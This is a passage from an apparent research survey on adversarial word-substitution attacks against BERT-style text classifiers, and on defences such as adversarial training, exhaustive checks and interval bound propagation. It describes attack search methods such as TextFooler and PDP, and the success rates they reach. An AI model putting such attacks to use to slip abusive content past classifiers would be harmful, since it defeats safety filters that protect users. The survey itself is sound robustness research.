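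The lenient and strict tests lead to opposite conclusions about TextFooler. It fooled RoBERTa on 99.4% of Mozes and colleagues' reviews, and 93% of those altered reviews kept their sentiment, so about 92% of the reviews yielded a real classification error. By Hauser and colleagues' standard, almost none of its successes against BERT would count. The lenient test is more relevant to adversarial and certified accuracy because both concern labels. A clumsy sentence that is still plainly negative should be labeled "negative". Someone trying to get abuse past a filter has to meet a higher standard, because the message must also keep its meaning for readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

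### How many valid attacks remain

Even with stricter filtering, TextFooler still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of the texts it attacked. In one case, changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's prediction. Chiang and Lee object that many of the remaining swaps are ungrammatical changes of word form, which the grammar checker misses. When they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news texts, the checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. Ungrammatical swaps make the examples less natural, but a reader who sees "films" for "film" still knows what the review means, so BERT's answer is still wrong.

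The true share may well be higher than 15%, because strict thresholds also remove good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found valid substitutes that fell below the thresholds of Morris and colleagues. With looser thresholds of 0.70 for words and 0.90 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 11.6% of AG News texts and 25.2% of Yelp reviews.

Herel and colleagues instead ran the attack and had five people check 100 of its successes on each dataset. They then multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of checked successes that passed. The last column shows the results when they repeated the test with their own sentence filter, which they trained on labelled data to better separate "good" from "bad".

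| Texts classified by RoBERTa | TextFooler's success rate | After human checks | After human checks, with the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 30.7% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 45.9% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 36.7% |

These figures may be too high, because the annotators judged whether two texts had "similar meaning", and Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call texts similar when only a few words differ. Even so, the results for tweets are hard to reconcile with the claim that BERT-type models are robust to valid substitutions.

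People can also find valid attacks by hand. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to fool RoBERTa by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. The workers succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews, and other readers agreed that the sentiment was unchanged in 58% of those successes, or about 28% of all the reviews.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark from 14 kinds of attack and discarded around 90% of the generated examples. Automatic filters first removed 60% to 80% of the examples, either because they did not also fool other models or because they changed too many words. Human annotators then rejected 50% to 70% of the remainder. The abstract attributes the frequently quoted 90% to changed meanings and misled annotators, but the filters removed most of those examples for other reasons. BERT-large scored 33.7 on the finished benchmark,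 compared with 85.8 on the ordinary version. This score confirms that many valid errors exist, but it isn't an adversarial accuracy, because Wang and colleagues kept only examples that had already fooled similar models.

### Synonymy does not chain

If a classifier gave every word the same vector as its permitted substitutes, no permitted substitution could change its prediction. Jia and colleagues show that this would also merge words that are linked only through a chain of substitutes. If "good" shares a vector with "decent", and "decent" with "passable", then "good" and "passable" must share one too. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that could not distinguish these words would be nearly useless, even though substitutions among them could not change its predictions. Smaller clusters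 do less damage, but Hauser and colleagues note that a published defence of this kind still limits what the network can express.

An attack that may replace a word more than once can drift further from the original meaning with each replacement. Alzantot and colleagues' original attack allowed this because it looked up neighbours of the current word rather than the original one. Jia and colleagues prevented such drift by defining every substitution set from the original sentence and allowing only one replacement per position. This also gives the certificate a fixed set of substitutions to cover, because replacing one word doesn't change which substitutions are allowed elsewhere.

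### How the choice of set moves both accuracies

Adding words to some substitution sets without removing any can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the new perturbation set contains every sentence in the old one. Certified accuracy normally falls too, because the proof must cover more sentences. Adversarial accuracy usually falls as well, although a search with a limited budget could miss attacks it would have found among fewer options. Removing words instead tends to raise all three figures.

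The rules for acceptable substitutions can greatly change the adversarial accuracy measured for the same classifier. For a BERT with 86% clean accuracy on MR, the attack success rates that Morris and colleagues measured imply an adversarial accuracy of about 12% under TextFooler's usual rules and 77% under the strict ones.

The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy can widen or narrow as the sets of permitted words grow. If the only permitted word at each position is the original, both accuracies equal clean accuracy and the gap is zero. If the sets are so loose that an attack breaks every example, both accuracies are zero and so is the gap. Gaps measured on different perturbation sets therefore cannot be compared directly.

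Perturbation sets that are too loose also cause correct behaviour to count as a failure. If "good" and "bad" may replace each other, then "a good film" and "a bad film" belong to each other's perturbation sets. A classifier that labels both correctly is therefore not robust on either, and no improvement in the model or the proof could change that.

Jia and colleagues' substitution sets are fairly cautious by comparison. Of the nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, the genetic attack that follows Jia and colleagues' rules was rated best at preserving meaning, though it scored only 2.67 out of 4. Readers did not label its texts significantly less accurately than unaltered ones. But that attack changed at most 20% of the words. The certificate also covers sentences in which every replaceable word changes at once, and these may read much worse.

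Cautiously chosen synonym sets leave out words that an attacker could still use, and a certificate does not cover those words. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours, so the certificate covers only the original word wherever one of them appears. If the set for "great" contains "excellent" and "superb" but not "terrific", a certified classifier may still get "a terrific film" wrong.

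## Adversarial training and the accuracy it gains

Adversarial training fine-tunes BERT on altered inputs, such as sentences with swapped synonyms, chosen to be hard for it to classify. In some experiments, this has raised BERT's adversarial accuracy by more than 30 points, but it does not provide a certificate of robustness.

### The objective, and why text makes it awkward

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each original text with the loss on the worst sentence in its perturbation set:

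min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner maximization searches for an attack that raises the model's loss, and the outer minimization trains the model against that attack. For images, the inner problem is manageable because the attack can use gradients to change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Words can't be changed slightly, since no word lies a tenth of the way from "film" to "movie", so the attack has to try whole words, which is slow. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries for an average IMDB review, so attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million queries. The adversarial examples also go out of date, because the text that raises the loss most can change whenever the model's weights do.

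Adversarial training stops its search early, so the loss it minimizes may be lower than the true worst-case loss. The training loss can therefore be low even if the search missed a harmful sentence.

### Training on attacked sentences

In the simplest approach, offline training, the developer fine-tunes a model, attacks each training example once, and trains a new model on the original and attacked examples together. Online training instead attacks the current model at every step, so that half of each batch consists of newly attacked examples.

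Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared the two using TextFooler and their own best-first search. The search hides words to find a promising position, tries substitutes there, and keeps a ranked list of the sentences it has reached. It can therefore return to an earlier sentence if one line of changes stops helping, which TextFooler cannot do. Both attacks could change at most 10% of the words, and the changes had to pass strict filters for grammar and meaning. These limits are partly why an undefended BERT still scored 41.2% on IMDB. A model counted as robust on an example only if both attacks failed, with 2,000 queries each.

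| Training on IMDB | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1× |
| Eight random rewordings per review | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8× |
| TextFooler, offline | 93.4% | 49.0% | 56× |
| Best-first search, offline | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60× |
| TextFooler, online | 93.8% | 67.4% | 58× |
| Best-first search, online | 94.2% | 78.9% | 271× |

Random rewordings gave better results than offline attacks in about an eighth of the computing time, probably because eight varied copies cover more of the perturbation set than one copy designed to fool a model that the developer then discards. Online training with the best-first search was far better than either, but a fine-tuning run that normally takes an hour would take over 11 days. None of the methods reduced clean accuracy.

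### Moving word vectors within a ball

A cheaper approach is to alter the word vectors, which can move by any amount, instead of the words. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add a perturbation δ to the vectors of the whole input and limit its overall length to a radius ε. Starting from a random δ, each step computes the gradient g of the loss and updates

δ ← Π(δ + α g / ‖g‖)

where α is the step size and Π pulls δ back to the ball's surface if it has gone outside. K steps need K passes forwards and backwards through the network. Standard adversarial training uses these passes only to find the final δ, but each pass also yields gradients for the weights at almost no extra cost. Some faster variants already made use of these gradients, and FreeLB does so by averaging them over all K steps and then updating the weights once.

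Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve performance on ordinary text, and it raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They did not test it against word substitutions, but Ivgi and Berant did, and found that it raised adversarial accuracy on IMDB from 41.2% to 62.5% while taking only 1.8 times as long as standard training. Their best online result was much higher, but FreeLB needed only a tiny fraction of the training time.

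Zhu and colleagues argue that their adversary is strictly stronger than one restricted to real words, because it can move vectors to points that match no word. This holds only if the ball of allowed perturbations contains the substitutes' vectors, and a small ball may contain none of them. Moving the existing vectors also cannot imitate a substitute that splits into a different number of word pieces.

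The size of the ball matters in practice. Li and colleagues varied it on AG News, where FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a radius of 0.01, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with no limit. Without a set radius, the number of steps limits how far the vectors can move, since t steps of size α take them at most tα from the starting point. Their variant, FreeLB++, removes the radius limit and takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

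### Training over the convex hull of the synonyms

A ball extends equally in every direction, including directions in which a word has no synonyms. The convex hull of a word's synonyms is a tighter region. It contains every weighted average of their vectors:

v̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ v(sⱼ), with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Here s₁, s₂, … are the words in the substitution set. Putting all the weight on one word gives that word's vector, so the hull includes every permitted substitute. When Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) projected word vectors onto a plane in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, the hull covered on average 8.4% of the area of the smallest enclosing ball and 29.2% of the area of the smallest enclosing rectangle.

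Their method, ASCC, uses gradients to search the hull. A softmax turns unrestricted numbers into positive weights that add up to one, which keeps the search inside the hull. A penalty on evenly spread weights pushes the result towards a real word. After ten search steps, training updates the network to give similar predictions for the original and altered vectors. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

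Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduced Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. The method draws random weights, then moves them by gradient towards a higher loss. It trains over a larger hull that also includes synonyms of synonyms. To classify a text, it draws several random points from the hull around each word and combines the predictions, counting confident ones more. With 16 draws, each classification takes 16 runs of the model.

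The larger hull is necessary because the classifier receives only the attacker's substitute, not the original word. It therefore draws points from around the substitute, some of which lie outside the original word's hull. In one test on IMDB, training on the smaller hull cut accuracy under the genetic attack from 75.4% to 30.4%. Without combining predictions, accuracy fell less, to 66.0%.

For BERT on SNLI, the full method raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6%, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%. But just adding attacked examples to the training data raised accuracy under the attack to 58.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the hull.

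### The defences under common conditions

Li and colleagues tested these methods on BERT against the same attacks. On IMDB, attackers could change at most 10% of the words and choose from up to 50 substitutes for each. The query limit increased with the length of the text. Defenders had to build their synonym sets from different word vectors than the attackers used, because a real defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker will use. The table gives accuracy on IMDB before and after each attack.

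| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Attacked examples added | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ uses no synonym list, yet it did best against all three attacks and slightly improved clean accuracy. Even so, at least one attack made it misclassify more than half of the reviews it had classified correctly. ASCC's accuracy was only 19.4% under TextFooler, compared with the 70.2% that Dong and colleagues had found under the genetic attack. The two experiments used different attacks, training settings and synonym sets, so the cause of the drop can't be determined from these numbers alone.

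Training on word vectors has produced less encouraging results in more recent tests. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) trained models with PGD, the older method that FreeLB modifies, and attacked all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences. BERT's accuracy rose only from 6.6% to 8.7% under TextFooler and from 28.1% to 34.3% under TextBugger. DeBERTa's accuracy rose by less than 0.2 percentage points under TextFooler and fell slightly under TextBugger. The gains may be small partly because Wang and Lin ran the attacks with default settings, whereas Li and colleagues had limited the share of words an attacker could change.

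### Whether the gains carry over

A model may learn to resist one search method without becoming robust to others. Ivgi and Berant tested for this by attacking their IMDB models with four search methods that all used the same permitted substitutions.

| Training | TextFooler | Best-first | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% | 73.1% |
| TextFooler, offline | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 67.7% |
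| TextFooler, online | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 81.1% |
| Best-first, online | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Offline training on TextFooler's examples helped against TextFooler but did little against the best-first and genetic attacks, and it left the model less accurate than an undefended one against random search. The gains from online training carried over well to other attacks. The model trained online against TextFooler gained 14 points of accuracy against TextFooler and almost 20 against the genetic attack, which was not used in its training.

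The defences help less against substitutions they were not trained on. On AG News, Li and colleagues trained two of the defences with and without the attacker's synonym set, then attacked them with TextFooler. Undefended BERT was 19.1% accurate under attack. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble was 44.9% accurate when trained with the attacker's set and 28.7% without it, so its gain over undefended BERT fell from 25.8 points to 9.6. ASCC's gain fell from 19.9 points to 9.1. The two synonym sets overlapped considerably, so an attacker using less similar synonyms might have lowered accuracy further.

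Adversarial training without synonym lists does not guarantee protection against every attack either. On AG News, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler to 51.5%, compared with 31.6% for FreeLB. But under BERT-Attack, which draws its substitutes from a language model, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, below FreeLB's 43.9%.

### Defences that obstruct the search

A defense can also raise adversarial accuracy by making harmful sentences harder to find. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, trained BERT on attacked examples and gave it a second output that flags suspicious texts. When a text is flagged, their system, ADFAR, replaces rare words and some others with randomly chosen common synonyms, then classifies the text again. Accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 12.4% to 89.2%, compared with 34.2%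 for ordinary adversarial training, and clean accuracy did not fall. On one-sentence film reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 16.9% to 66.0%.

The random replacements can undo an attacker's changes, but they also make the confidence scores that guide the attack unreliable. Bao and colleagues intended this second effect and used more randomization at test time to disrupt the search. The 89.2% is therefore a valid result against unmodified TextFooler, but it may overstate protection against an attack designed to handle random outputs.

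An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. They took the voting classifier that Ye and colleagues built from BERT and combined its answers on randomly reworded copies of each text in two ways. On AG News under TextFooler, the classifier kept 31.8% accuracy when they averaged the scores and 78.6% when they counted votes, with the same underlying BERT. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so changing one word rarely changes the result enough to guide the attack. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to this loss of guidance and recommend averaging when testing new defences. Wang and Lin describe a similar problem with extremely overconfident models, whose scores barely respond to changes in the text.

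### Why the gap can widen

Adversarial training rewards correct outputs on the altered inputs it tries. A proof by interval bound propagation depends on something else, namely how wide the ranges of the network's internal numbers become from layer to layer. Suppose that an input number x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a network computes

a = 5x, b = 5x − 1, score = a − b

The score is always 1, so if a positive score is correct, no attack can succeed. But interval bound propagation treats a and b as independent. It computes a range of −5 to 5 for a and −6 to 4 for b, which gives a range of −9 to 11 for the score. Because this range includes negative values, the method cannot certify the prediction. If the network used 0.1x in place of 5x, its score would still always be 1, but the computed range would be 0.8 to 1.2 and the proof would succeed. The adversarial training loss does not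 favor the second network, because it is the same for both networks on every input.

Adversarial accuracy can therefore rise a lot while certified accuracy hardly changes. Jia and colleagues found this with a small convolutional network when they added randomly reworded reviews to its training data, a simpler technique related to adversarial training. The same is likely true of BERT, but these experiments did not measure it. If a proof method certified none of the IMDB reviews with either training method, switching from standard training to FreeLB++ would widen the gap between accuracy under TextFooler and certified accuracy from 10.3 points to 45.3.

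Training can target a bound directly. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a matrix whose entries bound how fast each output can change with each input, and add the sum of the entries to the loss. In a recurrent network trained on IMDB, this penalty cut the sum from 96.5 to 45.3. Their 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" is the network's accuracy under the particle-swarm attack. They also report 90.6% under TextFooler in a comparison of BERT defences. This is not evidence of a tighter bound on BERT, because BERT supplies the word vectors and they derive the penalty only for recurrent, convolutional and state-space networks.

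Online training and FreeLB++ are effective but far from complete defences against attacks on BERT, and neither has yet provided any proof of robustness. Ivgi and Berant left certified training out of their comparison because its bounds become too loose across a transformer's many layers. Zhou and colleagues included interval-bound training for their smaller networks but left the BERT entry blank because it was unclear whether the method could be applied to BERT.

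## Exhaustive checks of a few substitutions

The simplest way to certify robustness is to run BERT on every version of a text that the attacker is allowed to produce. For full film reviews, this is practical only if the attacker may replace no more than a few words. Yang and colleagues measured the exact robust accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT this way for up to four replaced words. Within that limit, there is no gap between adversarial accuracy and certified robustness, because the check either finds a version that BERT misclassifies or proves that none exists.

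### Four problems and their difficulty

Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems that a robustness test might try to solve.

| Problem | Task | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Find a permitted sentence that the classifier gets wrong | NP |
| Minimize | Find the one that replaces the fewest words | NP-hard |
| Prove absent | Prove that no permitted sentence fools the classifier | coNP |
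| Count | Count the permitted sentences that fool it | #P-hard |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding a harmful sentence is in NP because running the classifier once confirms that the sentence is harmful. For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but there may be no short way to confirm that none exists. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. No known algorithm solves either kind in time that grows polynomially with input size. These classifications assume no restrictions on the network or the task.

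Fixing the radius r makes the proof much easier. To build a variant of an n-word sentence, choose r positions and fill each with any word from its substitution set. If the largest set has v words, the number of variants is at most

C(n, r) × vʳ

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of n. Each set includes the original word, so the formula also covers sentences with fewer than r replacements and counts some of them more than once. For a fixed r, the total grows no faster than (nv)ʳ, which is a polynomial in n. A computer can therefore test every variant in polynomial time.

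Take a 20-word sentence with five substitutes for each word, so that v is 6.

| Radius | Upper limit from the formula | Exact number of variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 101 |
| 2 | 6,840 | 4,851 |
| 3 | 246,240 | 147,351 |
| 4 | 6,279,120 | 3,175,476 |
| 20 (no limit) | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Polynomial growth can still require a lot of computation. IMDB reviews average 215 words. If every word had five substitutes, a review of that length would have about 205 million variants at a radius of three and 54 billion at a radius of four. Real reviews have fewer because many words have no suitable substitutes.

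### Exact results for BERT

Yang and colleagues took substitutes from HowNet and kept the five closest to each word by word-vector similarity. They ran the check on 200 randomly chosen test texts per dataset. The table gives the share of texts for which BERT classified every variant correctly.

| Radius | MR | IMDB | SNLI | Average time per certified IMDB review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.34% | 28.57% | 3 seconds |
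| 2 | 60.0% | 74.09% | 11.99% | 247 seconds |
| 3 | 43.5% | 61.52% | 7.63% | 6,448 seconds |
| 4 | 32.5% | – | 6.42% | – |

With 200 texts, a figure such as 61.52% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The IMDB and SNLI percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 200, so their actual sample sizes are unclear.

Replacing one word was enough to fool BERT on 71% of the SNLI texts, even though the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair, which averages eight words. This figure is exact for these substitution sets, but some of the apparent errors may come from HowNet substitutes that changed the sentence's meaning.

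At a radius of three, the check took an average of an hour and 47 minutes for a certified IMDB review but only eight seconds for a vulnerable one, because it stops at the first harmful sentence. Yang and colleagues did not report IMDB results at a radius of four because of the time required. If the time grew by the same factor as it did from two to three, the average certified review would take almost two days.

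The times are reversed for MR. At a radius of four, certified sentences took 46 seconds on average and vulnerable ones took 257 seconds. Certifying a sentence requires checking every variant, so the certified sentences must have had far fewer variants. Part of the 32.5% therefore reflects sentences with few possible substitutes rather than the robustness of BERT.

An exhaustive check treats the classifier as a black box, so it works for BERT without any analysis of its layers. It is also easy to audit, because anyone can rerun the classifier on the list of sentences. Yang and colleagues point out that when a complicated proof program reports that no harmful sentence exists, a user may wonder whether the program has a bug.

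### How much of the gap comes from the attack

A certificate for three replacements does not cover four, so the exact figures are only upper limits on robust accuracy when more replacements are allowed. To study those cases, Yang and colleagues designed a stronger attack, PDP (pseudo-dynamic programming), which tries to fool the classifier with as few replacements as possible.

PDP keeps a pool of the altered texts that have most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct label. At each step, it looks for the unused position where a replacement would lower that confidence most. It then tries every permitted word, including the original, at that position in every text in the pool, and trims the pool back to a fixed size. Without trimming, the search would always find the adversarial sentence with the fewest replacements, but the pool would grow exponentially.

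Yang and colleagues compared PDP with TextFooler and the particle-swarm attack on texts that BERT had classified correctly. All three attacks used the same substitutes and could change at most a quarter of the words. The table gives the success rates.

| Dataset | TextFooler | Particle swarm | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 33.8% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| IMDB | 71.4% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| SNLI | 63.6% | 58.7% | 84.5% |

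If a proof method certified none of the IMDB reviews, the gap would be 28.6 points with TextFooler and 10.1 points with PDP. At least 18.5 of the 28.6 points would come from harmful sentences that TextFooler missed, and a better proof could not remove those points. By the same calculation, at least 31.2 of the 66.2 points on MR would come from sentences that TextFooler missed. Yoo and colleagues found a similar spread between search methods on MR, so the result does not depend on PDP alone.

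The exhaustive results roughly show how much each attack missed. TextFooler could change about five words in an average MR sentence, but BERT still classified 59% of all test sentences correctly, after adjusting for clean accuracy. The exhaustive check reduced this figure to 60% with two replacements and 32.5% with four. PDP reduced it to 31%, much closer to the true value. The comparison is approximate because the samples differ and the limit of a quarter of the words allows more changes in longer sentences.

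Attacks can miss simple errors. Huang and colleagues list some that an exhaustive check found after a gradient-guided attack had failed. In one, a small network's prediction for a review changed from positive to negative when "gives" replaced "provides" in the phrase "that hollywood too rarely provides".

With other attacks and smaller radii, the looseness of the proof can account for nearly the whole gap. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tested small convolutional networks on every text an attacker could make by inserting, deleting or replacing one character. For one type of network trained on AG News, accuracy was 47.90% under a strong attack and 47.87% under the exhaustive check, but interval bound propagation certified only 27.77%. The looseness of the proof therefore accounted for 20.10 of the 20.13 points between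 adversarial and certified accuracy. Across all twelve combinations of dataset and training method, accuracy under the attack was at most 0.17 points higher than under the exhaustive check.

When only one edit is allowed, a harmful edit is easier for an attacker to find because the search does not have to cover combinations. The exhaustive check is also practical in this case. It took 16.2 seconds per text, slightly less than the 16.8 seconds for interval bound propagation, which still had to run every variant through the first part of the network. But when Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed two edits, the exhaustive check ran out of time.

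### Larger vocabularies and larger radii

Even single-word substitutions take a lot of computation to check exhaustively if the attacker may use any word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, considered all 30,000 or so words in a classifier's vocabulary. With that many choices, a 30-word sentence has about 900,000 variants that differ by one word, and a dataset of 10,000 such sentences has nine billion. The researchers used gradients to rank the replacements most likely to succeed, tested those first, and stopped after a long run of failures. Like any attack, this search gives only an upper limit on robustness.

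Checks at small radii still cover a useful share of real attacks. Xu and colleagues found that 49.2% of successful TextFooler attacks against BERT on MR changed only one word, as did 17.0% of successful attacks on AG News. A check at a radius of one would catch every such attack whose replacement word is in its substitution sets.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, found upper and lower limits on the largest safe radius instead of computing it exactly. The radius is how far word vectors may move, so it can't be compared with a number of words. A search for harmful substitutions gave the upper limit, and a proof based on linear bounds gave the lower one. For some texts and small convolutional networks, the proved radius was wider than the whole space of word vectors, so replacing the chosen word with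 any other word, related or not, could not change the prediction.

A developer can also redesign the classifier so that an exhaustive check covers changes to every word. *Robust Encodings* (Jones et al., 2020) does this for typos. Before BERT reads a sentence, the system replaces each word with a representative of its cluster, a group of words that share possible typos. Most misspellings of a word lead to the same representative. On SST-2, an attacker who could put one typo in every word had an average of 10⁹⁷ versions of each sentence to choose from, but for 66% of the sentences, all versions gave BERT the same input. Most of the other sentences produced only a handful of different inputs to check.

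Averaged over six tasks, this system had 76.1% clean accuracy, 73.4% adversarial accuracy and 71.3% exact robust accuracy. Ordinary BERT had 86.2% clean accuracy but only 6.6% accuracy under a similar attack. The guarantee lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Jones and colleagues suggest that the approach would extend to synonyms, though merging words could be more damaging there because chains of synonyms can connect "good" to "bad".

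### Sampling instead of checking everything

When a full check is impossible, sampling can estimate what share of a text's variants the classifier gets right. Yang and colleagues call this share PR:

PR = correctly classified variants / all variants within radius r

The tester draws N variants at random, with every variant equally likely, and uses the share that the classifier labels correctly as the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

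Pr(|estimate − PR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to choose

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most 0.025 with 99.5% confidence requires at least 4,794 samples, and Yang and colleagues used 5,000. The number of variants does not appear in the formula, so 5,000 samples are enough whether a text has a million variants or 10³¹.

They applied the measure to 1,000 test texts per dataset, with a radius of a quarter of each text's length. On IMDB, BERT's estimated PR was above 0.9 for 90.66% of the reviews, yet PDP had succeeded on 89.9% of the reviews it attacked. If the two samples are comparable, BERT withstands most random rewordings of at least 80% of reviews, but an attack can still find a rewording of each that causes an error.

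Yang and colleagues argue that this explains why BERT works well in ordinary use despite being easy to attack. If writers choose among synonyms roughly at random, they will rarely choose a combination that BERT misclassifies. On this view, the misclassifications are ordinary mistakes on plausible text.

The argument depends on whether random variants resemble what people write. Writers choose words to suit the context, whereas uniform sampling gives an awkward synonym the same chance as a natural one. Uniform sampling also favours heavy rewording. In the 20-word example, 95% of the variants within a radius of four change exactly four words. PR is therefore not very informative about light edits, which are probably more common.

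A high PR offers little protection against an attacker. If a text has a PR of 0.9, one in ten of its variants is harmful, so an attacker guessing at random would need ten tries on average and would succeed within 22 tries about 90% of the time. Even if the model classifies all 5,000 sampled variants correctly, the guarantee above allows up to 2.5% of the variants to be harmful, and a guided attack does not rely on random guessing to find them.

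Average-case and worst-case measures can rank models differently. Yang and colleagues report that BERT had better PR scores than a small recurrent network on all three datasets. But in their exhaustive check of SNLI at a radius of one, the recurrent network was robust on 43.1% of the texts and BERT on 28.57%.

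## Certified training with interval bounds in small models

An exhaustive check runs the classifier on one variant at a time, so it cannot cover a full review in which every word may change. Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers all the variants at once. It works through the network layer by layer, computing a range for each number that contains every value the number could take on the perturbation set. Researchers first used IBP on image classifiers. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues applied it to text in 2019, and both groups found that it certifies few examples unless the developer also trains the network to keep the ranges narrow.

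### From word vectors to a range of scores

In Jia and colleagues' version, IBP starts by drawing a box around the vectors of the permitted words. Write φ(w)ⱼ for the j-th number in the vector of word w. For position i in the text, the lower and upper sides of the box are

ℓᵢⱼ = min over w in S(x,i) of φ(w)ⱼ

uᵢⱼ = max over w in S(x,i) of φ(w)ⱼ

The box contains the vector of every permitted word, but also many points that match no word, since a word with eight neighbours contributes only nine vectors. For each operation in the network, a rule then turns the ranges of the inputs into a range for the output.

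- **Linear layers.** If the output is a·x + b, its range runs from μ − r to μ + r, where μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b is the output at the centre of the box and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2. Here |a| is the list of weights with the minus signs removed.
- **Increasing functions.** An example is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The lowest output comes from the lowest input and the highest from the highest, so the range is σ(ℓ) to σ(u).
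- **Products.** The extremes always occur at the ends of the two input ranges, so IBP multiplies the four pairs of ends and keeps the smallest and largest results. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, and the range is −4 to 8.
- **Softmax.** This function turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight at position c is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible, which gives the upper limit exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), with the sum over the other positions. The lower limit swaps the roles of ℓ and u.

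The first two rules came from earlier work on images. Jia and colleagues added the last two, for products and softmax, because recurrent networks multiply internal values and attention uses both operations. Each rule is exact for a single operation, but the ranges don't capture how values depend on each other. For example, if two positions both have scores between 0 and 1, softmax gives each a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. The upper limits add to 1.46, although the actual weights always add to 1.

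IBP ends with a range for each label's score. It certifies the text if the bottom of the correct label's range is above the top of every other label's range. With two labels, the network can output a single number whose sign decides the label, and the whole range must then lie on the correct side of zero. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

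### How a proof can fail on a robust example

Suppose a text consists of one word with one permitted substitute. Their vectors are (1, 2) and (2, 1), the network's score is x₁ + x₂ − 2.5, and a positive score means the classification is correct. Both words score 0.5, so the classifier is robust on this text.

The box lets each coordinate lie between 1 and 2. By the rule for linear layers, the centre of the score's range is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.5 and its radius r is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The score is −0.5 at the corner (1, 1), which does not correspond to a word. The proof fails because the range includes negative scores.

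The bound is loose because the sides of the box run parallel to the axes while the two words lie on a diagonal. A change of coordinates removes this looseness. If a first layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂ for each word before IBP builds the box, the words become (3, −1) and (3, 1). Then s is 3 throughout the box, and the score s − 2.5 is 0.5. But if IBP built the box around the original vectors and then passed it through the same layer, s would range from 2 to 4 and the proof would fail as before.

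Jia and colleagues built a layer of this kind into all their networks:

φ(w) = ReLU(g(φ_pre(w)))

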